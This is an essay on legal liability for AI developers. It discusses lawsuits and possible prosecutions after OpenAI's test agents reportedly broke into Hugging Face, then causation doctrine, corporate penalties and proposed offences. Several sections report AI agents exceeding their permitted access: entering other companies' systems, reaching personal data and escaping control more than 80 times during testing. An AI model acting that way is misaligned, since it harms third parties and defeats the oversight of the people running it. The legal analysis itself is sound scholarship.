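Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, said at a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". The Act is broader, because it does not require anyone to have built a tool for crime. A company that ordered an ordinary coding agent to break into a rival's network could be guilty even though it had created the model for lawful work. Patel added that it would be wrong to punish developers when a criminal alters a lawful model, but no outside criminal was involved in the Hugging Face attack.

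Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". By 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, partly because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack into other networks.

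In a September 2026 interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus, Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout argued that investigators should establish what the companies knew before anyone assumes they knew nothing.

That demand is reasonable because most of what the public knows about OpenAI's state of mind comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May and June. A grand jury could demand the internal messages from those months and question the staff who decided not to stop the test. This evidence might confirm OpenAI's account. But if it showed that a manager knew agents were inside other companies' systems and let them continue for the sake of the results, prosecutors would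 have much of the evidence of intent that they now lack.

### California's lawsuits

Civil claimants acted first. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

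This prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew they would enter Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. Hugging Face would be a much more natural claimant, but LASST's founder said the company was not taking action. LASST is seeking a court order but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

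On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit against OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, exposing anyone with a connected computer to attack. He also claims that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public about that testing. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, it failed to follow its own policies, including the continuous monitoring called for in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

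The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily break-ins, and OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said most of the cases it had identified were of low severity, with little or no impact. But OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

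Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena he served on 30 September. State lawyers say that the company gave the state public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the state has seen little of the internal evidence that would show who knew what.

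Neither of Bonta's claims requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended its agents to break in, so the state avoids the main obstacle to a hacking prosecution. Chicago's nuisance suit against gun makers failed partly because too many other people's decisions came between the makers and the shootings. No human decision outside OpenAI came between its tests and the break-in at Hugging Face. The nuisance claim is still uncertain, since American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as pollution and blocked roads. The claim that OpenAI misled the public is more conventional. The state can compare what the company said about its testing with what it did, as prosecutors did with the carmakers.

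The state wants an injunction, an order to remove the danger, the surrender of money OpenAI gained from its violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements or the people who saw them. In a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million calculated in that way. For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction limiting how it tests its models might still matter more than the money.

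OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. Pusateri described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since the attack, and the company said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support OpenAI's point that other labs have the problem too, but the claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what OpenAI itself said.

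Other American authorities are investigating. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is examining several AI developers over risks to consumers' digital security.

### Australia considers criminal charges

Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He also said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

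Australian prosecutors would face a similar obstacle to American ones, because under the country's Criminal Code a person commits the basic hacking offence only by intending to cause the access and knowing that it is unauthorised. But the Code also lets prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, without finding a guilty manager. Bonta's accusation that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development above safety would be more useful to an Australian prosecutor than to an American one. The prosecutor would still have to connect that culture to hacking in particular, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was only supposed to be researching medicine spending.

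## Who or what caused the harm?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no outsider's decision came between the company's tests and the damage. In most other AI cases, the developer can blame somebody else. If a man plans an attack with a chatbot, for example, the developer can argue that it did no more to cause the attack than the company that printed his map. He is usually an adult who chose to carry it out, and he could have found the same information in a library. He may also have used the chatbot through an app that another company built and supervised.

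The point about the library concerns but-for cause because, if it is right, the attack would have happened without the chatbot. The man's own choice concerns proximate cause because a court may decide that it makes the developer too remote from the harm.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after taking heroin, oxycodone and several other drugs. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin. American federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for a dealer if someone's death "results from" using the drug. One expert witness called the heroin "a contributing factor", and another thought Banka would have been much less likely to die without it, but neither could say that he would have lived. The trial judge told jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

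In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that conviction. Justice Antonin Scalia read "results from" as requiring a but-for cause, not just a contributing one, and used baseball to explain the difference. If a team wins 1–0, the victory results from its one home run, whereas an early home run in a 5–2 win only contributes. Burrage still faced up to 20 years in prison for selling the heroin, an offence that does not require proof of a death.

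A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause. Scalia gave the example of a man weakened by several diseases who is then poisoned. The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it, even though the diseases contributed. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. That argument is relevant, but it rebuts his parents' claim about causation only if he would probably have died when he did even without the chatbot.

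The argument about the library has a similar gap, because the test is what the user would have done without the chatbot, not what he could have done. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot when a market opens. He would have found the hours on the market's website in a minute. Another attacker has given up twice because he couldn't understand what he read, and he goes ahead only after a chatbot answers his questions. Every fact it gave him may have been public, but the chatbot could still be a but-for cause of the attack.

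Speeding up a harm can also count as causing it. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat something as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. A chatbot that saved an attacker a week of research might therefore be a cause of the deaths, and an attack a week later might have killed different people.

The but-for test works badly when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If one attacker fatally stabs a man just as another shoots him in the head, each could say that the victim would have died anyway. Courts generally make an exception to the test and hold both responsible, though Scalia did not need to decide whether federal law has this exception. Two AI developers could be in the same position if a user got complete instructions from each of their chatbots.

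In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted one federal statute, so the decision does not settle what state prosecutors must prove. The Court listed decisions from California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington that accept a "substantial" or "contributing" factor as a cause. An AI developer charged with homicide in one of those states could face a looser test than Burrage did.

### Turning a higher risk into a probability

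Often nobody can show what one particular person would otherwise have done, so lawyers use statistics about groups. The usual measure is relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Suppose that 100 in every million people suffer some harm without using a chatbot, and that 150 in every million suffer it when they use one. The relative risk is 1.5. Of the 150 harmed users, 100 would have suffered the harm anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's harm is 50 out of 150, or a third. The general formula is:

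Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Probability that the exposure caused a given harm | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | No |
| 2 | 50% | Exactly even |
| 10 | 90% | Yes |
| 20 | 95% | Yes |

A civil claimant has to show only that causation is more likely than not. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) report that some courts let a jury decide the case once the relative risk exceeds 2. They also list the assumptions behind the formula:

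- The study measured a real effect, and not bias or chance.
- The claimant resembles the people in the study.
- The exposure did not merely bring forward a harm that was coming anyway.
- The exposure does not interact with another cause. Smoking and asbestos, for instance, together raise the risk of lung cancer far more than the sum of their separate effects.

*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, treats the formula's result as a minimum because an exposure can also make harm occur sooner. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not prove that the exposure was probably harmless.

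An average can also hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The formula gives 80% for someone in the first group and 9% for someone in the second. Chatbots may well follow this pattern, with little effect on most users and a large effect on a few who are isolated or delusional. A family that could show their son belonged to the vulnerable group would have a much stronger case than the average suggests.

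Evidence about the individual can help in the same way. If the family can rule out a cause that accounts for half of the 100 harms that happen without a chatbot, 50 of those harms remain, alongside the 50 caused by the chatbot. The probability that the chatbot caused the harm then rises from a third to a half.

If courts relied on the statistics alone, the rule would give developers odd incentives. A developer whose chatbot raised a risk by half would cause one in three of its users' harms and pay for none of them. If the chatbot tripled the risk, the developer would cause two in three and might have to pay for all of them. Courts could avoid this by awarding every victim damages in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the harm, but most American courts do not award damages for injuries that way.

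Prosecutors have a harder problem because they must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. Scalia asked whether it would be enough that a drug made death "50 percent more likely", or 15, or five. "Who knows", he answered, and he thought such uncertainty was incompatible with that standard. His highest figure is a relative risk of 1.5, which gives a probability of only 33% that the drug caused a particular death. Even the link between smoking and lung cancer would leave some doubt about an individual, since people in a British study who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of the disease about ten times as often as non-smokers, which gives a probability of 90%. Courts do not fix a percentage for reasonable doubt, but if they convicted on a relative risk of 20 alone, about one defendant in 20 would not have caused the harm.

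### How much difference does AI help make?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models of the time, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

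Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. These numbers were too small for the trial to detect a modest effect. The researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a case depended on that ratio, the formula would give 30%, too low for a civil claim. The top of the range would give 62%, and the bottom would mean that AI made success less likely.

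AI did seem to speed up part of the work, since the group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which supports developers who say that people can get the same help elsewhere.

These results are already dated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. A developer that relied on the 2025 trial to defend a current model would be using evidence about a much weaker product.

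AI made far more difference in a study of biology questions answerable at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That was the most extreme case, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. The models alone also often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that more skilled users would have gained more.

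Neither study measured actual attacks, and a correct answer or a successful experiment is only one step towards carrying one out. Researchers also could not ethically run a trial in which a chatbot encouraged violence or suicide. They would have to compare people who already use chatbots with people who do not, and the results could mislead because people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

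For these reasons, the record of the conversation will usually be better evidence than an average across users. It can show what the user knew at the start, where he got stuck, and whether he had changed his mind before the chatbot replied. It can also show whether the chatbot encouraged him. The argument that he could have found the same information in a library does not apply to encouragement, because a book cannot respond to a reader who says he is having second thoughts.

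### When someone else makes the final decision

A developer may be a but-for cause of harm and still escape liability because another person's decision broke the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated a free, informed and deliberate crime or suicide as such a break. For example, a shop that sells a hammer has not legally caused a murder that the customer later commits with it.

The chain of causation is more likely to hold if the later decision is the danger that made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk cannot simply blame the burglar, because burglars are the reason to guard keys. The chain is also more likely to hold if the person who made the later decision was a child, seriously ill or under someone else's control. The Crumbleys' case had features of both, because their son was 15 and the school had shown them his drawing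 of a gun on the day of the shooting.

It is less clear how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. Knowing that some users will commit crimes is a weak basis for blaming a developer for one murder. But if its own tests show that a safeguard fails in long conversations with suicidal users, the developer can foresee suicides without knowing who will die. This could be enough for a negligence claim.

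A court can find that words alone caused a death. Conrad Roy was 18 and had attempted suicide several times. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and kept in touch with him mostly by phone and text message. At first she urged him to get help, but in the summer of 2014 she began pressing him to kill himself and scolding him for delaying. On 12 July he began an attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. Carter told him over the phone to get back in. He did, and he died while she listened without calling for help.

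A judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the state's highest court, upheld the verdict in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). The judge found that Carter's messages over the previous two weeks were reckless but did not cause Roy's death, because Roy was still making his own decisions. Roy broke what the judge called a "chain of self-causation" when he left the truck. Carter then ordered him back in, and the judge found that this order overpowered the will of a vulnerable, mentally ill young man and caused his death. The judge thought it irrelevant that Roy might have tried again on another day.

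The *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* argued that Roy caused his own death and that nobody had proved he would have lived if Carter had called for help. The second argument would matter more if a family's only complaint were that a chatbot had failed to alert anyone than it does when a defendant has also given an order.

The nearest equivalent would be a chatbot that told a user to continue after he had written that he wanted to stop. Prosecutors would have better evidence than they had against Carter. Nobody recorded her calls with Roy, and the case relied heavily on a text message she sent a friend weeks later, whereas a developer may have the full conversation. But if a chatbot discussed suicide with a user for months and never told him to continue after he wanted to stop, its messages would be more like Carter's earlier ones, which the judge did not treat as the cause.

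Carter also knew that Roy was in danger when she spoke. If nobody at an AI company had read the conversation, prosecutors would have to show that an earlier reckless decision, such as weakening a safeguard, led to the fatal reply. *Carter* would be little help to them in a case like Florida's, unless the chatbot had somehow overpowered the gunman's will. Courts in other states do not have to follow it.

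### Developer, deployer and user

A long supply chain does not by itself protect a manufacturer. A wholesaler who passes on a dangerous heater in a sealed box did nothing to make it dangerous. A company in the middle of the chain matters more if it changed the product or ignored a danger. If a deployer turned off a developer's safety filter against clear instructions, the developer could reasonably blame the deployer. That defence would be weaker if the developer knew many customers did this and kept supplying them.

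Civil courts can divide the damages among everyone at fault. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose on the advice of an AI system. The developer never tested the model on doses, the software company that deployed it removed a pharmacist's check, and the nurse ignored an obvious warning sign. All three are but-for causes of the harm. A jury that set the damages at $10 million might assign 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the nurse. In some American states, the patient could collect the full sum from any one of them, which helps when the others cannot pay.

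Prosecutors can charge several people over one death. Each is found guilty or not guilty, however careless the others were, and guilt is not divided among them by percentage. In practice, prosecutors may choose to charge the person whose fault is easiest to prove.

They did this after the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

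Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Uber's software had braked in time. Investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor safety assessments and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Just Security takes the case as a sign that it is hard to prosecute creators of autonomous technology unless they clearly foresaw a danger or disregarded a known one. That point concerns state of mind, and causation alone cannot explain why Uber faced no charge. Vasquez's lapse was simple to describe and involved only her, while Uber's involved many engineers and managers over many months.

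The case sets a worrying pattern for AI agents, which often ask a user to approve risky steps. Someone who has clicked "approve" 200 times that day may not read the next request, just as a driver's attention drifts when a car has driven itself safely for hours. If each click shifts the blame to the user, a developer has more reason to ask for approvals than to make the agent safe.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to trace fault back from an AI system's behaviour to the people who shaped it. They do not want to make AI a legal person. Courts would instead examine three features of the system as evidence about those people:

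- *Goal-directedness*, or what the system was pursuing, stands in for intent.
- *Predictive processing*, or what it could anticipate, stands in for foresight.
- *Safety architecture*, or its built-in safeguards, stands in for the standard of care.

A court would then place these findings on a graph that links the developer, anyone who later modified the model, the deployer and the user. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can call its model a general-purpose tool. The graph is meant to show whose choices made the copying likely.

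This method would at least make it harder to blame only the driver for the Tempe crash. The disabled emergency braking and the reliance on one person's attention would be evidence of how careful Uber was, and the system's detection of the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact would show that it had information it failed to use.

Of the three features, safeguards are the most useful evidence of a crime, because people chose them and usually recorded their reasons. Foresight is weaker evidence, because a program's prediction does not show what any manager knew. Goals are the least reliable guide to intent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their aim for more than two days, but OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. Mukherjee and Chang's graph would therefore be more useful to a civil jury dividing damages among several companies than to a prosecutor.

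## When is criminal punishment out of proportion?

Even if prosecutors can prove that an AI developer caused a death, the punishment may be too severe or fall on people who do not deserve it. Critics have raised this worry about corporate prosecutions for decades, while others complain that large companies and their executives are treated too leniently.

### Prison for careful managers

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets American courts convict managers who did not know about a violation. Suppose an executive at an AI company hires good engineers, pays for outside tests and reads every report, but an AI agent escapes through a flaw that nobody had found. Prison would be unjust, because the executive did nothing wrong.

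In practice the doctrine is less harsh than it sounds. Managers can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and judges have roughly matched penalties to fault. Park was fined $250, while the DeCosters, whom a judge found negligent, were sentenced to three months in prison. But the powerlessness defence might not help the careful AI executive, who could have cancelled the test. A law could protect such people by allowing only a fine when a manager was not at fault, a short prison term for negligence, and a long one for recklessness or knowing violations. Even when the sentence is only a fine, a conviction can end a manager's career if it also bars them from their industry, as happened to Purdue's executives.

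Prosecutors can also choose not to bring charges. Matthew Galeotti promised in a 2025 speech, *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, that the Justice Department would not charge companies or people over regulatory violations involving digital assets, such as operating without a licence, unless they knew of the specific legal requirement and wilfully broke it. The promise does not cover AI, and a later administration could withdraw it.

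### What happened to Arthur Andersen

A company's punishment can also hurt employees who had no part in the crime. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, which audited the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as regulators began to examine Enron's accounts, Andersen's managers repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's policy on destroying old documents, and staff then destroyed a great many.

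According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), Andersen and the Justice Department discussed a guilty plea, but the talks broke down. In March 2002, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice. The jurors deadlocked after seven days and convicted Andersen after three more. Clients had already been leaving, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. Thousands of employees who had never worked for Enron lost their jobs.

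In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict Andersen even if it "honestly and sincerely believed" that its conduct was lawful. The firm had collapsed about three years before the ruling.

*Indicting Corporations Revisited*, a law journal article, calls the prosecution misguided. It argues that civil sanctions can target the guilty part of a business and do much less harm to innocent people, so prosecutors should charge a company only if no civil sanction would deter it.

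Convictions rarely destroy large companies. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. According to his figures, as reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of 51 convicted companies were still trading on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

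These figures may understate the danger, because prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If prosecutors offered deferred prosecution agreements to the most fragile companies, the 51 that were convicted would have been unusually likely to survive. Markoff himself would keep such agreements for companies if a conviction would threaten their core business. Andersen was one of these, since an auditor depends on its reputation for honesty and a convicted firm could not audit public companies.

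An AI developer would probably be less vulnerable than Andersen, because it does not need a licence to release a model in the United States. But it could lose government contracts, and customers might stop trusting it with their data. Under the federal prosecutors' manual, quoted by NBC New York, prosecutors should consider such harm, but its "mere existence" is not enough to rule out a prosecution.

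Large civil penalties hurt innocent people too. Shareholders have less reason to complain, since they would have kept the profits if nobody had discovered the wrongdoing, but employees may lose their jobs. An equity fine, which a company pays in new shares, would protect employees better than a cash fine of the same size.

### Two developers and one accident

Suppose two AI developers skip the same safety check before testing an agent. Each test has a 1% chance of shutting down a hospital's computers and killing ten patients. One developer's test does this, and a judge sends its head of testing to prison for ten years. Nothing goes wrong at the other developer, and its head of testing keeps her job, though she made the same choice with the same information.

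Philosophers call this problem moral luck, because people blame each other partly for results that nobody controlled. A legislature could avoid it by punishing the risk itself. Before the tests, each manager faced a 1% chance of ten years in prison, so the expected sentence was about five weeks. Sending everyone who skips the check to prison for five weeks would keep the expected sentence the same without leaving punishment to chance. The law already treats drunk drivers this way, since police can arrest them before they hit anyone.

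Inspectors would have to find the developers whose tests went well, though. If they caught only one in four, the sentence would have to rise to about five months, and luck would matter again because three in four would escape punishment. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a test was dangerous even though it caused no accident.

The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that punishing people according to results works like a lottery. Both managers took the same chance of a long sentence, so in that sense the law treated them equally. That may not comfort the one who goes to prison, but the patients' families would object if the court ignored ten deaths. Many legal systems compromise by punishing a dangerous act and adding to the sentence if somebody dies. For AI developers, I would put more weight on the risk than most homicide laws do, since running a test that could kill thousands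 of people is worth punishing before anyone dies.

An accident does not prove that a developer was careless. Suppose one test in ten skips a safety check and has a 1% chance of an accident, while the others have a 0.1% chance. In 10,000 tests, the 1,000 careless ones would cause about ten accidents and the 9,000 careful ones about nine. Nearly half of the accidents would follow careful tests, so a court that treated every accident as proof of recklessness would often be wrong.

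### A product with a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and some of them will commit crimes whatever developers do. About five people in every 100,000 worldwide die by homicide each year. If a billion chatbot users killed people at that rate, they would kill about 50,000 a year even if chatbots had no effect on them. Some of the killers would have asked a chatbot about weapons or the police. A prosecutor could therefore list many murders involving even the most careful developer's chatbot, and the list would grow as the chatbot became more popular.

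A rate is more informative than a count. The figures for these two chatbots are invented:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Violent crimes in which it gave dangerous help | 200 | 20 |
| Crimes per million users | 0.2 | 2 |

Chatbot A appears in ten times as many crimes as chatbot B, but chatbot B's rate is ten times higher. Even comparing rates could be misleading if chatbot B attracts angrier or more isolated people. The fairest comparison is between similar users of the two chatbots, or between versions of the same chatbot with and without a particular safeguard.

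A developer can be at fault even if its chatbot rarely gives dangerous help. Suppose tests show that a $20 million filter would have blocked the dangerous help in 150 of chatbot A's 200 cases. Refusing to add it would be evidence of negligence, and of recklessness if managers had seen the results. The filter would cost two cents per user for chatbot A and two dollars per user for the smaller chatbot B, so A's developer would have less excuse for leaving it out. A's developer would also have more warning of the problem, because it would see more failures.

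### Fair notice and political prosecutions

People should be able to find out what is a crime before they act. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand, or that let officials enforce them arbitrarily. When the meaning of a criminal law remains in serious doubt, courts choose the reading that favours the defendant, under the rule of lenity.

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown to another state. The law covered stolen motor vehicles, and the justices thought its wording suggested vehicles that run on land. They wanted criminal laws to give a warning in "language that the common world will understand". The Court quoted this passage again when it overturned Andersen's conviction. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* describes how the judges in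 *Amazon v. Perplexity* also read the hacking law narrowly to give defendants fair warning. They worried that Amazon's broader reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using a shopping assistant.

Recklessness is a less precise standard, especially in an industry with few accepted safety practices. But it requires awareness of the risk, so a conviction should rarely come as a complete surprise. A developer that publishes safety rules also knows what it has promised, though this gives it a reason to publish vaguer rules.

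Even when laws are clear, prosecutors can choose their targets unfairly. Techdirt quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might have been keener to bring charges if a Chinese developer had built the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. Most state attorneys general are elected, and charging an unpopular company may win them votes.

American defendants can challenge a selective prosecution, but they must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and had an improper motive, such as racial or religious bias or a wish to punish protected speech. If prosecutors charged only OpenAI over escaped agents, the company could point to similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. It would still have to prove an improper motive, and prosecutors may legitimately charge one company before its rivals because its incident was the most serious.

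Elon Musk called the French search of X's offices a "political attack". Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that investigators were examining whether X had boosted far-right content, as well as the sexualised images made by Grok. Musk's accusation is more plausible for the alleged boosting, which concerns political speech, than for sexual images of children. The Paris prosecutors answered that they wanted X to obey French law because it operates in France. Investigating judges now run the case, so the prosecutors do not have the final say.

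The European Commission has given a similar answer about the €120 million regulatory fine it imposed on X, partly for misleading users with blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the Commission was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". Politics can protect a company from punishment as well as lead to it. In September the U.S. Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine, the second time in three months that it had intervened in court for one of Musk's companies.

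### Are the penalties too small?

Compared with what large manufacturers earn, criminal penalties over dangerous products have been small.

| Company | Criminal penalty | Annual revenue | Time needed to earn the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2015 | $900 million | $152 billion | About two days |
| Toyota, 2014 | $1.2 billion | About $250 billion | Less than two days |
| Boeing, 2021 | $243.6 million | $58 billion (2020) | A day and a half |
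| Airbus, 2026 | €225,000 | €69 billion (2024) | Less than two minutes |

The penalty needed to deter a company depends on the harm and the chance of being caught, while revenue shows what the company can afford. Regulators value a life at about $13 million, so the 124 deaths attributed to General Motors' ignition switch amount to $1.6 billion of harm, before counting injuries. The company's penalty, together with about $595 million in payments from the compensation fund, came to $1.5 billion. That would have been nearly enough if General Motors had been certain to be caught. If it had a one-half chance of escaping, the total needed was $3.2 billion, twice the harm.

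Executives of large companies often escape charges. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, helps run a public registry of federal corporate prosecutions. His paper *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) found 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged employees or officers in only 34% of these cases. Most of the 414 people they charged were middle managers, and only 26 were chief executives. Of the 308 people convicted, 42% went to jail. About 15% of the prosecutions failed, an unusually high rate for white-collar cases.

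In *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, Garrett (2020) extended the count to 2018 and found charges against individuals in 134 of 497 agreements, or 27%. The share fell even though a 2015 policy directed prosecutors to focus on individuals. Garrett thinks it is often hard to prove what one person in a complex organisation intended. He does not want prosecutors to charge individuals instead of companies, because only the company can pay large fines and change how it works.

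Managers of small companies are charged more often than those of large ones. In the year to September 2025, federal judges sentenced 110 organisations, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Two thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7% were publicly traded. Prosecutors had separately indicted at least one related individual in 62% of the cases. These figures leave out deferred and non-prosecution agreements, which many large companies receive. The median fine was $500,000, but a few very large fines raised the average to $38 million. In the same year, federal courts sentenced individuals in 66,662 cases, according to the Commission's *Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*.

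Corporate prosecutions have also become rarer. Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) counts 1,001 in President Clinton's second term and 382 under President Biden. Lawyers disagree about what has happened since. Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* describes a slowdown, while Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* reports no dramatic change in the number of cases but says companies paid less than in recent years.

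Garrett (2023), in *Written Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee of the Judiciary*, concluded that the American system of negotiated deals "does not adequately deter". He wanted judges to supervise the deals more closely. He also noted that deferred prosecution came from a 1974 law meant partly to give young, non-violent offenders a second chance.

Current policy is more lenient towards companies that confess. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The policy covers every federal crime except antitrust offences. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that companies that narrowly fail to qualify can still get a non-prosecution agreement, with a fine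 at least 50% below the bottom of the usual range and no outside monitor.

This should encourage companies to report, as Arlen and Kraakman wanted, but they recommended a lower fine for companies that do, not immunity. In 2025, under an earlier version of the policy, prosecutors declined to charge the insurer Liberty Mutual, which gave up about $4.7 million. Its Indian subsidiary had paid about $1.5 million in bribes and made nearly $5 million from them, Paul Weiss reports. A company that only has to return its profit loses little by breaking the law. The profit from a dangerous AI test could also be far smaller than the harm it causes.

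AI developers may find it hard to qualify for this protection. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the company must have had no existing duty to disclose the misconduct, and the Justice Department must not have already known about it. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, so if a developer also reported an incident to federal prosecutors, they would have to decide whether that report was voluntary.

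## What offences could be written for AI developers?

American prosecutors have no offence written for dangerous AI models, so they must rely on general crimes such as manslaughter, fraud and hacking. More specific offences would punish a developer for hiding safety information, leaving out safeguards, building a prohibited system or contributing to a user's crime. Some of these offences already exist for other technologies.

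### Hiding safety information

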